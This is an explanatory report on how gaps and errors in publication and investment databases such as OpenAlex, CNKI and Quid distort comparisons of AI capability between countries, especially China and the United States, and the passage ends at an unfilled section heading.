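# How gaps in research and investment databases distort comparisons of countries' AI capability

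## What do databases count when they compare countries in AI?

Comparisons of countries' strength in artificial intelligence (AI) usually rely on counts of research papers, citations, patents, investment in companies, and new AI models. The governments, journalists and think tanks that quote these numbers usually take them from reports, which draw on a few large databases. Many of these databases exist mainly to help librarians find articles or investors find start-ups. Every such database omits some records it should include and includes some it should not. If these errors are more common for one country than for another, the comparison between the two will be wrong.

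The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), ranks China ahead of the United States in AI publications but far behind in private investment. Chinese institutions accounted for 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and American ones for 7.3%, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. The report puts private investment in 2025, meaning venture capital and other private financing of companies, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The publication figures come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work that a nonprofit runs, and the investment figures come from Quid, a commercial data company.

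### From an event to a statistic

Two invented cases illustrate what these databases count. The first is a paper with six authors, four at American universities, one in China and one in France. The second is a $20 million funding round for a company in Hefei, China, that makes software for inspecting factory parts.

Databases can count the paper or the round only after someone makes it public. Companies and armed forces may never write up their research, according to the *Documentation* for the publication dataset of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Nobody knows how much of this hidden work exists. The Hefei company might announce its round without giving the amount. Quid logged 5,505 private AI funding events worldwide in 2025, and 324 had no disclosed size.

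Next, some source has to record the event. The publisher of the six-author paper will probably register it with Crossref, an agency that issues permanent identifiers for articles, and the authors may also post it on arXiv, an open repository for papers that have not yet gone through a journal. A paper in a Chinese-language journal may appear only in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest database of Chinese-language journals and theses. For the funding round, Quid relies on Capital IQ and Crunchbase, two commercial databases of companies.

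The big databases then collect these records. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, the catalogue continuously pulls in records from Crossref, arXiv, PubMed and thousands of university repositories, and merges those that describe the same work. The six-author paper may well arrive twice, from arXiv and from the journal, and it will be counted twice if the matching fails. ETO, which merges several catalogues into one collection of more than 280 million articles, finds matching harder when a paper's title or abstract appears in different languages in different sources. So a country whose researchers publish in two languages can gain duplicates here as well as lose papers.

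Databases also differ in how they select publications. Most choose journals and then index the articles in them, which keeps the records tidy but excludes everything in other journals. OpenAlex indexes works first and sorts out the journals afterwards, so its coverage is wider but its records are messier. In one two-week cleanup, its staff merged 27,728 duplicate journal records, many of them for the same journal under a translated or older name.

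Software then has to decide whether each paper is about AI, and the choice of software matters a good deal. For the AI Index, Stanford HAI takes the papers that OpenAlex files under computer science and runs a topic classifier over their titles and abstracts, so a paper on spotting tumours with neural networks can be left out if OpenAlex files it under medicine. ETO trained its models on the subject tags that arXiv authors give their own papers, and runs them only on articles with an English title or abstract. Hélène Draux, a data scientist at the research technology company Digital Science, used ready-made subject codes instead in *Research on artificial intelligence*. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, while EducationWorld reports a Digital Science count of 60,000 for the same year. The underlying databases also differ, so this fourfold gap isn't due to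 classification alone.

Databases label companies even more crudely. Quid searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and the AI Index keeps companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Whether the Hefei company is counted depends on how its profile is worded. The OECD uses a longer keyword list for its AI statistics site, OECD.AI. The list, described in the methodological note *Preqin data*, has terms for techniques and applications such as "computer vision", so it might well include a maker of inspection software. Such loose matching can also let in a company that added "AI" to its website to attract investors.

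Databases then have to credit each item to a country, and for many papers they can't. OpenAlex tries to match the employer that authors state in free text to a known institution. In the AI Index, 39.3% of AI publications for 2024 have no known country, a jump that Stanford HAI thinks likely reflects changes in the metadata. OECD.AI also uses OpenAlex, and reports in its note *OpenAlex* that institutional affiliations are available for only about 51% of AI publications there. Where a paper gives no affiliation, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's recent work, which can credit the wrong country if the author has moved. A funding round is credited to the company's country, wherever the investors are, so if the Hefei company moved its headquarters to Singapore, its later rounds would count as Singaporean.

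China's 17.8% is a share of a total that includes papers not assigned to any country. Excluding those papers raises China's share to about 29% and the American share to 12%. The ratio between the two countries stays at 2.4 to 1, but this is the true ratio only if the unassigned papers split between China and the United States in the same proportion as the assigned ones, which is not guaranteed.

### Coverage and spurious records

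All of these losses and gains fit into one short formula:

O = cN + e

N is the true number of items (or dollars) for a country, and c, the coverage, is the fraction of them that the database records. Spurious records, e, are entries that should not count, such as duplicates, items credited to the wrong country, and articles from paper mills (businesses that produce fake or near-worthless papers and sell authorship on them). O is the observed count, the number in the report.

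Write the formula once for each of two countries and divide:

O₁ / O₂ = (c₁N₁ + e₁) / (c₂N₂ + e₂)

If there are no spurious records and coverage is the same for both countries, c cancels and the observed ratio equals the true one. A database that misses half of everything, evenly, is useless for measuring the size of world research and perfectly good for ranking countries. (Spurious records do no harm to the ratio either, provided each country has them in the same proportion to its real output.) The trouble starts when the rates differ. Suppose country A publishes 1,000 papers and country B publishes 800:

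| | Country A | Country B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of papers | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
| Count with 70% coverage of both | 700 | 560 | 1.25 |
| Count with 60% coverage of A, 90% of B | 600 | 720 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus 150 spurious records for A and 10 for B | 750 | 730 | 1.03 |

Uneven coverage puts the wrong country in front. The spurious records in the last row put A back in the lead, but only because they partly offset the uneven coverage, and A's lead is 3% instead of the true 25%. Removing only the spurious records from this database would therefore make the ranking wrong again.

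There is no reason to expect missing or spurious records to be spread evenly across countries. A database that relies on English-language sources will tend to miss more from a country that publishes heavily in another language. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) tested the effect of removing low-quality journals from Scopus, Elsevier's publication database. In NCSES's *Technical Appendix*, the filter changes India's count by 13.09%, China's by 6.96% and the American count by 1.50%. These figures show how unevenly a single filter can affect countries, but they are not rates of fakery, because low-quality journals also carry honest papers.

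The formula also gives the break-even error, the size of coverage error that would make two countries equal on a measure. If spurious records are few, the true ratio is the observed ratio multiplied by c₂/c₁. For American and Chinese private investment to be equal, Quid's coverage of American deals would have to be 23 times its coverage of Chinese ones. With complete American coverage, that means recording only about 4% of Chinese private investment by value. China's 2.4 to 1 lead in papers would disappear with a much smaller error, if OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese papers were 2.4 times its coverage of American ones. If OpenAlex instead misses a larger share of Chinese papers than American ones, China's real lead is larger than the observed one.

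### One joint paper, two ways to count it

Better data won't settle how much credit each country should get for a paper with authors in several countries. Under full counting, every country with at least one author gets one credit, so a six-author paper from the United States, China and France produces three credits. Under fractional counting, the countries divide one credit among them. In OECD.AI's note, which uses this example, the United States gets 4/6, China 1/6 and France 1/6.

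Stanford HAI uses full counting, and so does ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset behind CSET's country comparisons. OECD.AI offers both full and fractional counting. NCSES uses fractional counting for national output and full counting for international collaboration, and warns that the two sets of values are not directly comparable.

The counting method can change the ratio between countries as well as their totals. Suppose Chinese researchers write 300 papers on their own, American researchers write 200 on their own, and they write another 100 together with equal numbers of authors on each side. Full counting gives China 400 papers and the United States 300, a ratio of 1.33 to 1. Fractional counting gives them 350 and 250, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Full counting moves the ratio between close collaborators nearer to 1, and China and the United States do collaborate closely in AI.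 Ellis (2025) reports in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* that China is the strongest partner of AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The effect looks small for science as a whole. In its 2020 figures, NCSES found the same trends under both methods and only a slight difference in how the American and Chinese totals compare.

### Who runs the databases, and who uses them

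Most publication counts come from four commercial or nonprofit catalogues: OpenAlex, Elsevier's Scopus, Clarivate's Web of Science and Digital Science's Dimensions. CSET and ETO run a fifth collection, the Merged Academic Corpus, which combines others. Investment figures come mostly from Crunchbase, Capital IQ (whose data the AI Index gets through Quid) and Preqin, a British capital-markets data firm.

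| Report or site | Papers from | Private investment from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index (Stanford HAI) | OpenAlex | Quid, using Capital IQ and Crunchbase |
| Country Activity Tracker (CSET and ETO) | Merged Academic Corpus, which includes OpenAlex | Crunchbase |
| OECD.AI (OECD) | OpenAlex | Preqin |
| Digital Science's AI reports | Dimensions | – |

Three of the four sources, the AI Index, the Country Activity Tracker and OECD.AI, draw on OpenAlex, and two of the three with investment data draw on Crunchbase. Agreement about papers among the three that use OpenAlex is much weaker confirmation than it looks, because a Chinese journal missing from OpenAlex may be missing from all of them. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes CSET's counts and notes that they miss research published only in languages other than English. Disagreement between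 sources is more informative. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses Preqin's data, puts the American lead over China for 2025 at about 14 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 in Quid's data.

A report can also keep its name while its sources change. According to CSET, an older version of the Country Activity Tracker drew on Dimensions, Web of Science and CNKI, among others. CSET included CNKI because it reasoned that a count of AI research depends on the language and place of publication. ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to some Chinese sources, and CNKI is not among the corpus's current five sources. ETO's *Documentation* for the tracker now states that its mainly English-language sources miss many Chinese-language publications. Comparing an old tracker figure with a new one therefore means comparing two different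 databases.

### An accurate count of the wrong thing

Everything so far concerns database error, where O differs from N. A separate problem is that N itself may have little to do with how capable a country's AI is, and fixing a database does not solve this.

Even a complete count of AI papers would mostly measure the output of universities. Among AI publications in 2024 with a known affiliation, 68.1% came from academia and 11.5% from industry. Notable AI models, however, come mostly from industry. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of them, selected by hand for their technical, historical or citation importance. Of the 95 models on its list for 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one came from academia alone.

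Quid's private investment series excludes companies' internal research, their capital expenditure, public funding and all publicly traded companies, as Our World in Data (2026) notes in republishing it. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, equivalent to over half the American private investment total, which includes none of it. These exclusions follow from the definition of private investment, so readers are mistaken if they take the figure for a country's whole spending on AI.

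Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% on performance rankings. That percentage isn't directly comparable to ratios of investment or paper counts, which are on different scales. Still, someone who knew only the investment figures would have expected a far wider gap, and someone who knew only the paper counts would have expected China to lead.

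## How much research in Chinese and other languages do publication databases miss?

Until a few years ago, almost everyone who compared countries' research output used Web of Science or Scopus, and both favour work in English. Mongeon and Paul-Hus found in 2016 that English-language journals are overrepresented in both databases, a bias other researchers had criticised for at least a decade. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, add that Western, English-speaking companies run both databases, and that both often leave out preprints, conference proceedings and papers in repositories.

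Databases that index few non-English journals miss very little American research but a great deal of Chinese research. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), citing the China Association for Science and Technology, reports that Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,300 articles in 2023. Chinese researchers published about 728,700 that year in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, which is part of Web of Science. An analyst using only the Science Citation Index would therefore miss more than half of China's natural-science articles.

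When OpenAlex launched in 2022, its wider coverage seemed likely to fix this problem. It inherited most of its records from Microsoft Academic Graph, a huge catalogue that Microsoft closed in 2021. OpenAlex has largely fixed the problem for some countries, but its data for China produced a very strange graph.

### China's rise and fall in OpenAlex

Zheng and colleagues used a June 2024 copy of OpenAlex to count the articles, preprints and conference papers of the ten most productive countries from 2000 to 2023, about 43 million in all. They kept only papers that OpenAlex labels as English. China's count rises steeply to match the American count in 2011, then falls sharply to a low in 2016. None of the other nine countries shows this pattern, and in Web of Science and Scopus China's output grows steadily throughout.

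Zheng and colleagues tested whether OpenAlex had mistakenly credited other countries' papers to China and later corrected the error. They found 301 institutions listed as Chinese that had papers in 2011 and none in 2016, then looked up the 50 with the most papers. All 50 are in China. This test can't catch errors at institutions that appear in both years, but the other explanation they tried leaves little unexplained.

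That explanation was a change in OpenAlex's sources. OpenAlex has 2011 papers from 4,506 journals for which it has no 2016 papers. Those journals supplied about 41% of China's papers in 2011, and 92% of those papers (204,442) had come from CNKI. Other journals stayed in the database but with far fewer papers. Among the 7,903 journals present in both years, the 50 with the steepest drops went from 55,536 papers to 114, and 49 of those 50 had come from CNKI. CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of China's papers each year from 2003 to 2011, 34.7% in 2014 and 1.6% in 2016. The hump disappears when the CNKI records are excluded.

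CNKI, a Chinese-language database, can inflate counts of papers in English because its articles usually carry an English title and abstract, which OpenAlex uses to infer a paper's language. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 CNKI papers labelled as English from each of seven years and checked the full text by hand. They report that 99% were in Chinese, but the table in their appendix, which adds 36 papers from 2020, lists 700 of 736 as Chinese, or 95%. Among papers labelled as English that came from other sources, only 43 of 898 were in Chinese. Most of China's output that OpenAlex labelled as English for 2011 was therefore not in English.

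The reason the CNKI records stopped coming is less certain. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI tightened access for overseas users, which would have blocked automated harvesting by OpenAlex or by Microsoft before it. They call their evidence circumstantial because they could not see the intake systems of CNKI, OpenAlex or Microsoft. Their explanation fits a finding by Zhang and colleagues that more than 94% of the articles OpenAlex holds from China's core journals carry a Microsoft identifier. OpenAlex therefore inherited nearly all of these articles and has added few of its own.

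Including CNKI's records can reverse the trend in China's research output. The percentages above imply that OpenAlex holds about 548,000 Chinese papers labelled as English for 2011 and 361,000 for 2016, a fall of a third. Without CNKI's records, the count rises over the same five years from between 164,000 and 219,000 to about 356,000, an increase of at least 60%. An analyst who uses 2011 as a base year and leaves these records in will get the direction of the change wrong, and may not know that there was a choice about including them.

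The apparent tie with the United States in 2011 does not mean much either, because OpenAlex was adding an arbitrary share of China's Chinese-language papers to the country's English-language papers. Its coverage of the Chinese-language papers was never complete. Zheng and colleagues compared OpenAlex with CNKI for Tsinghua University and Peking University and found that OpenAlex had captured a low and erratic share of their Chinese-language articles, even in the years when the harvest was working.

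The evidence above covers research in every field, and AI may be less affected than most because the hump consists of journal articles, while AI researchers also publish heavily at conferences and on arXiv. But journals still accounted for about 60% of AI publications in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, so an AI series from OpenAlex that starts before 2016 needs checking. Zheng and colleagues suggest dropping every record whose web address points to CNKI. This excludes the Chinese-language literature but leaves a series that measures the same thing every year.

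From 2016 onwards, OpenAlex's count of China's papers that are actually in English is almost identical to the counts in Web of Science and Scopus, although it is slightly below Web of Science's until 2020. Comparisons of English-language output that start in 2016 therefore avoid this fault.

### How much of the Chinese-language literature OpenAlex holds

Measuring what a database lacks requires a separate list of what exists. Zhang and colleagues used Peking University Library's guide to China's core journals, which covers 1,987 Chinese-language academic journals and serves as a reference in Chinese research evaluation. For the articles in those journals, they used Wanfang Data, one of China's three big journal aggregators. One of the authors works for Wanfang, which gave the team access to its full database.

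OpenAlex has 734 of China's 1,987 core journals, or 37%. It has about 1.5 million of the 6.5 million articles in those 734 journals, or 24%. That 24% leaves out articles in the journals that OpenAlex lacks. If those journals are about as large as the ones it has, OpenAlex holds about 9% of all articles in China's core journals. Zhang and colleagues also found 192,108 articles that are in OpenAlex without a correct journal identifier. Including them raises the estimate to about 10%.

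Coverage varies a lot by subject, and OpenAlex has 70% of the core journals in biology but 8% of those in literature. Industrial technology, the heading that includes computing in China's library classification, is near the average, with 34% of the journals and 27% of the articles in them. Coverage peaks around 2010 and is much lower for recent years, so the gap is probably widest in the years that matter most for AI.

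Most of the articles that OpenAlex does have would still not count towards China, since only 44% of them have a linked institution. OpenAlex may also count some Chinese articles twice, because it collects records from J-GLOBAL, a Japanese index that may list the same article once in English and once in Japanese. But J-GLOBAL accounts for only about 1% of the sample, so these duplicates offset very little of the loss.

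These numbers allow a rough estimate of what the gap does to the AI Index's comparison, in which China leads by 2.4 to 1. Suppose that Chinese AI papers divide between Chinese-language and international journals as natural-science articles did in 2023, and that OpenAlex holds all of the international ones and a tenth of the rest:

c = (728,700 + 0.1 × 997,300) / (728,700 + 997,300) ≈ 0.48

If OpenAlex's coverage of American papers is complete, China's true lead is 2.4 / 0.48, or about 5 to 1. That estimate is probably too high, because AI researchers have more reason than most scientists to write in English. Even a correction half as large would be bigger than most of the year-to-year changes that people argue about.

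### Indonesia, Russia, Africa and elsewhere

OpenAlex's broad coverage has had almost the opposite effect on Indonesia, which is among the ten most productive countries in OpenAlex for 2022 but not in other datasets. Zheng and colleagues sampled 1,000 Indonesian papers labelled as English, 200 from each of five years between 2000 and 2023, and found that a relatively high proportion were in another language. Of the 1,000 papers, 632 were open access. Open-access local journals are easy to harvest, so OpenAlex collects large amounts of Indonesia's domestic literature, while it has lost most of China's.

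The same check on South Korea and France found few mislabelled papers, although both countries have national databases and OpenAlex includes some of their contents. This suggests that publishing in a language other than English doesn't by itself put a country at a disadvantage in OpenAlex. Outside harvesters' access to a country's domestic journals seems to matter more.

The evidence on Russia is less clear. When Zheng and colleagues compared OpenAlex with Web of Science for twelve countries, the two databases disagreed most about China, Indonesia and Russia. Language labels are unreliable for Russian too. Céspedes and colleagues checked 6,836 OpenAlex articles and found that about 14.7% had the wrong language label, which overcounted English and undercounted Russian and Chinese. OpenAlex has since improved its labels, but analyses that filtered an older copy by language still contain the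 errors.

Alonso-Alvarez and van Eck found that OpenAlex covers more African publications than Web of Science or Scopus does. But its data on institutions is worse than theirs, so a paper from Nairobi may be in OpenAlex without being counted in Kenya's total.

Japanese is the most common language for titles after English in the corpus that CSET and ETO run, at 5%, according to ETO. But ETO acknowledges in the documentation for its Research Almanac, a tool for tracking research trends, that Chinese is the most common language in academic publishing after English. A corpus that reflected the world's publishing would therefore have more titles in Chinese than in Japanese.

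### AI papers with and without CNKI

The studies discussed so far cover research in all fields. For AI alone, CSET was once able to measure the gap directly because its merged corpus included CNKI. East View, a Minneapolis company, supplied CNKI's content in the United States, according to CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*. A CSET data brief on counting AI research shows publication trends from that corpus with and without CNKI. Including CNKI almost certainly raises China's count and leaves the American count about the same, because CNKI mainly holds work by researchers in China.

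The amount of research that databases miss is hard to estimate, but two editions of the AI Index give some idea. Both used publication data from CSET. The 2023 edition's data included CNKI, a Chinese research database, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used a new version without it.

| AI publications worldwide | 2023 edition (papers from 2021) | 2024 edition (papers from 2022) |
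|---|---|---|
| All | 496,010 | 242,290 |
| Journal articles | 293,480 | 232,670 |
| Conference papers | 85,090 | 41,170 |
| Preprints and other repository papers | 65,210 | 5,070 |
| Theses | 29,880 | 700 |

The AI Index's count of AI papers published in 2021 fell by about half between its 2023 and 2024 editions. The 2023 edition counted 496,010, while the 2024 edition puts growth from 2021 to 2022 at 1.1%, which implies about 240,000 for 2021. Comparing the latest totals in the two editions would therefore wrongly suggest that the world's AI research halved in a year. The new numbers "differ slightly" from the old ones, according to a footnote in the 2024 edition.

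The whole drop cannot be attributed to the loss of CNKI, because CSET also removed Dimensions, added OpenAlex and two other sources, and replaced the software used to identify AI papers. Journal articles and theses, which CNKI holds in large numbers, account for roughly 100,000 of the 256,000 papers lost from the 2021 count. Some of those 100,000 will have come from Dimensions, so the figure is at best a rough upper limit on the journal articles and theses lost with CNKI. The fall in preprints can't have much to do with CNKI, since both editions include arXiv. A more likely explanation is that the new corpus counts a paper as a journal article when it has appeared both on arXiv and in a journal.

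The older total, from the 2023 AI Index, also has problems, because CSET ran its classifier only on English papers and searched Chinese papers for AI keywords. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommends this combination but reports that the classifier performs much better than the alternatives on English text. The Chinese part of the total therefore probably contains more papers that may not be about AI than the English part does. The AI Index included Chinese-language papers found this way only in 2023, because CSET first used the keyword method for that edition and the next one counted only English-language papers.

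In that year's edition, China accounted for 39.8% of the world's AI journal articles and the United States for 10.0%. The 2024 edition has no national shares of AI papers, so readers couldn't see how the new corpus affected China's share.

### When the counts changed

Outsiders lost access to Chinese-language research in two stages. OpenAlex's supply of CNKI records dried up between 2012 and 2016, and in 2023 paying customers lost access to parts of CNKI. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) shows its subscribers which parts were suspended and which had come back. Under a platform-wide suspension, subscribers could not see even citations and abstracts. For dissertations in seven subject series, East View expected to offer only abstracts and index entries for the time being.

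ETO attributes its loss of Chinese-language data to unspecified "Chinese policies." In response, it limited its Research Almanac to English-language papers, and it warns users not to draw definitive conclusions about China's total output from the tool. A paper qualifies if it has an English title or abstract, so most of the CNKI papers in OpenAlex's hump would pass. ETO's count of Chinese papers is therefore probably limited mainly by what its sources cover, and less by the language filter.

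ETO's documents don't give a date for the removal of CNKI, but it was very likely 22 November 2023. The AI Index of spring 2023 lists CNKI among the corpus's sources. The appendix to the April 2024 edition lists it among the exclusions, and the charts there credit CSET data from 2023. ETO's change log has an entry for 22 November 2023 about new underlying data sources, without naming any, and the Research Almanac's log records a major data update on the same day.

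The labels on public charts took much longer to catch up. Although its appendix described an English-language subset, the 2024 AI Index still introduced its publication figures as English- and Chinese-language. The same wording appeared in Our World in Data's *Number of articles* (2025), a chart built on CSET's data from April 2025. It remained in the next update, *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), and was still online in mid-April 2026. On 27 April 2026, Our World in Data updated the description to say that the data cover papers with an English title or abstract and that many Chinese journals are missing.

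Chinese-language papers dropped out almost two and a half years before April 2026, but a reader who compared archived copies of the chart could easily conclude that they dropped out that month. The chart doesn't show the earlier date, so the reader would need the change log and the 2024 appendix to find it.

ETO logged another update to the corpus on 16 October 2025, and Our World in Data refreshed its chart six days later. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO removed Web of Science, losing about 7% of its publications, and added more than 3.5 million country affiliations. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. If so, it did little harm to comparisons between countries, whereas nearly all of the loss from removing CNKI fell on China. ETO also corrected affiliations, which lowered some national counts in 2025,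 so small movements in the chart around that date may reflect these corrections.

### Does the leading work appear in English anyway?

Missing Chinese-language papers may matter less to someone who cares only about the frontier of AI, because there is a reasonable case that Chinese researchers publish their best work in English. China's English-language output is large, and OpenAlex has covered it about as well as the commercial databases have since 2016. CSET found that China's share of highly cited AI papers, those above the 90th percentile for citations, passed the American share in 2016. About 17% of China's highly cited AI papers in 2021 had American co-authors, and those papers are presumably almost all in English. An analyst can therefore find plenty of influential Chinese AI research without reading Chinese.

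Citation data can't fairly test whether important work also exists in Chinese. A paper can look influential only if the database holds both the paper and the reference lists of the papers that cite it. Zhang and colleagues found reference lists for just 7% of the core-journal articles in OpenAlex. A Chinese-language paper cited by hundreds of other Chinese-language papers could have a citation count near zero there. CSET's analysis also left out every publication with no recorded citations to or from other publications. This is a sensible way to remove junk, but it also removes real papers whose citation links are missing. The lack of highly cited Chinese-language papers in these databases is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

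The available information about the missing papers supports the objection more than the citation data do. OpenAlex lacks about 4.9 million articles from the 734 core journals it partly covers. Medicine accounts for 35% of these, industrial technology for 22% and agriculture for 12%. Any AI papers among them are more likely to be about reading scans or inspecting machine parts than about new ways to train models. East View's *Rapid Developments in AI Research* gives a similar impression of CNKI's contents. It counts more than 4,700 Chinese patents, journal articles, dissertations and theses about AI from June 2021 alone, and its examples, all patents, include air filters, forest-fire warning systems and simulators for practising intubation. East View sells access to CNKI and so has a reason to make its contents sound impressive, but these examples don't suggest that CNKI contains unnoticed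 frontier research.

The objection is probably right about the most advanced research, but it fails for most other things people use paper counts to measure. Someone asking how widely Chinese hospitals, factories and farms are trying out AI would want the missing papers. They also matter for estimating how many people a country trains. The AI Index reported 29,880 AI theses for 2021 in its last edition to use CNKI data, and 700 for 2022 in the next edition. Few of those theses will have advanced the field, but each was written by a student who spent months or years working on AI.

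## Why do published figures for China's share of AI papers differ so much?

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI papers run from 18% to 44%. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index gives 17.8% for 2024, while the previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gives 23.2% for 2023, so China seems to have lost almost a quarter of its share in a year. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses the same catalogue as Stanford HAI, OpenAlex, but gives 29.6% for 2023 and 35.9% for 2025. The highest figures come from CSET, which tried four ways of identifying AI papers in its own collection and got Chinese shares between 35% and 44%.

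| Source | Papers from | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2023 | 23.2% | 9.2% | 2.5 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Hung | 2025 (provisional) | 35.9% | 12.0% | 3.0 |
| CSET, four methods | 2010 onwards | 35–44% | 13–14% | 2.7–3.4 |

Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science, analysed AI papers from 2000 to 2024 in the Dimensions database. According to Ellis, he found that China's output in 2024 matched the combined output of the United States, Britain and the European Union.

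That finding is consistent with the 17.8% figure, though it sounds far more dramatic. In the 2026 AI Index, the United States has 7.3% of AI papers and Europe 11.1%, together about 18%, which is almost the same as China's share. The ratio between China and the United States also varies much less across sources than China's share does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which papers are counted in the total.

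### Papers without a country

The AI Index's totals include papers with no known country, and these unknowns grew from 20.7% of the total in the 2025 edition to 39.3% in the 2026 edition. Removing them from both years means dividing each share by what is left:

China, 2023: 23.20 / (100 − 20.65) = 29.2%

China, 2024: 17.76 / (100 − 39.25) = 29.2%

China's share of papers with a known country did not change. Its apparent fall comes entirely from growth in the unknown category. The apparent fall in the American share has the same cause. Stanford HAI reports that the American share declined by 3 percentage points in 2024 (its two editions show a drop of 1.9), but among papers with a known country it rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.0%.

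Taken literally, the published shares would mean that China published roughly 10,500 fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. Output would also have fallen in the United States, Europe and India, although the world total grew by 6% that year.

Papers with no known country also explain most of the gap between the AI Index's figures and Hung's. Hung downloaded country shares from OECD.AI, which add up to 100% across countries and so exclude these papers. For 2023, Hung's 29.6% is very close to the AI Index's corrected 29.2%. Hung's figures leave out about half of the AI publications in OECD.AI's data, even though they look more complete than the AI Index's.

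The corrected shares still depend on where the papers with no known country came from. China's share for 2024 would be 57.0% if all of these papers were Chinese and 17.8% if none were. The United States' share would similarly range from 46.5% to 7.3%. To draw level with China, the United States would need a share of these papers 27 percentage points larger than China's, but its share of the papers with a known country is 17 points smaller. For 2023, it would have needed a share of the unknown papers 68 points larger than China's. China's lead is therefore close to certain in the 2023 data, and likely but less secure in the 2024 data.

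Papers with no known country probably aren't split among countries in the same proportions as other papers. In CSET's data, 35% of arXiv papers have no known country, compared with 13% of papers from top AI conferences. About 25% of arXiv papers have an author at an American institution and only 9% have one at a Chinese institution, so the papers with no known country probably include many American preprints. But they probably include many Chinese journal articles too, since OpenAlex lacks a linked institution for most of the articles it holds from China's core journals.

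The AI Index's figures on universities, companies and governments, which exclude unknown affiliations, also suggest that affiliations did not go missing at random. Between the two editions, universities' share of Chinese AI papers fell from 84.5% to 54.7%, and government institutions' share rose from 7.0% to 25.1%. No country's research system changes that much in a year, so either OpenAlex lost university affiliations much faster than others, or it changed how it labels institutions.

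A rough calculation shows how much missing country data could matter. The 2026 edition counts about 62,500 AI papers in repositories such as arXiv, and about 101,000 with no known country. The calculation assumes that none of the repository papers has a known country, and that they divide like arXiv's identifiable papers, about 38% American and 14% Chinese. It also assumes that the other unknown papers divide like the known ones. China would then have 25.5% of all AI papers and the United States 18.4%, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

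This test is deliberately unfavorable to China. Some repository papers have a known country, and CSET's arXiv figures cover physics and mathematics as well as AI. China still leads, but the size of its lead depends heavily on papers with no assigned country.

### What counts as an AI paper

There is no agreed list of AI papers to check a count against. CSET ran its four methods on the same 72.6 million papers, all published since 2010:

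- Keyword search looks for any of 104 English or 35 Chinese terms, such as "neural network", in the title and abstract.
- Fields of study uses software to compare a paper's text with descriptions of academic fields drawn partly from Wikipedia. A paper counts if AI or machine learning is among its three closest subfields.
- The arXiv classifier is CSET's English-only model trained on arXiv subject tags, six of which count as AI.
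- Research clusters are groups of papers that cite one another. If most of the papers in a cluster look like AI, the whole cluster counts.

| Method | AI papers found | With Chinese text | China's share | US share | Top-conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 26% | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 21% | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 19% | 38% | 14% | 81% |
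| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 16% | 35% | 13% | 76% |

The four methods often disagree about which papers count as AI. About 5 million papers qualify under at least one method, but only 595,000 under all four. Yet the American share of AI papers hardly changes from one method to another.

China's share varies by nine points across the four methods, and the methods rank in the same order by China's share as by their share of papers with Chinese text. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement about what counts as AI comes from how well each method handles Chinese. The keyword search gives China its highest share and is the only method that checks each paper's Chinese text directly. CSET did not test its Chinese keywords on Chinese-language papers, so it is unclear how many of the extra papers the search finds are about AI.

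The last column shows how many of about 88,000 papers from top AI conferences each method found. The test is imperfect. The arXiv classifier had an advantage because its training data included many of the same papers. But one of the papers it rejected measures trade on an anonymous online marketplace, and that rejection seems correct.

Training data also affects which papers a classifier counts as AI. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) had a GPT chatbot label papers, then trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier reached 82% accuracy, nine percentage points higher than the arXiv-trained model.

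Keyword lists also go out of date. Beckert and Kroll (2024), in *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"*, compared several published definitions and found that none covered the field fully. The OECD's 2020 list has 168 terms, and expert reviewers judged 39 of them, including "robot" and "image processing", somewhat general. CSET's list has neither "transformer" nor "large language model". An analyst who uses an old list will count many image-processing papers and may miss some of the work behind current chatbots.

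Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index uses two definitions of an AI paper. To count AI papers in the natural sciences, it searches Web of Science for seven terms, such as "deep learning" and "generative AI". Its main count uses a classifier with about 15,000 computer science topics, of which 2,369 concerned AI in the version used for the 2025 edition. The classifier looks for topic names in the title and abstract, then for related words, and then adds the broader topics above each match. A paper that mentions only a specialised technique can therefore count as AI.

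This broad approach labels 40.9% of OpenAlex's computer science papers as AI, which probably explains much of the fourfold gap between the AI Index's total for 2024 and Hook's. The gap barely affects the comparison between countries, because China matches the United States and Europe combined in both counts.

### Preprints, joint papers and unfinished years

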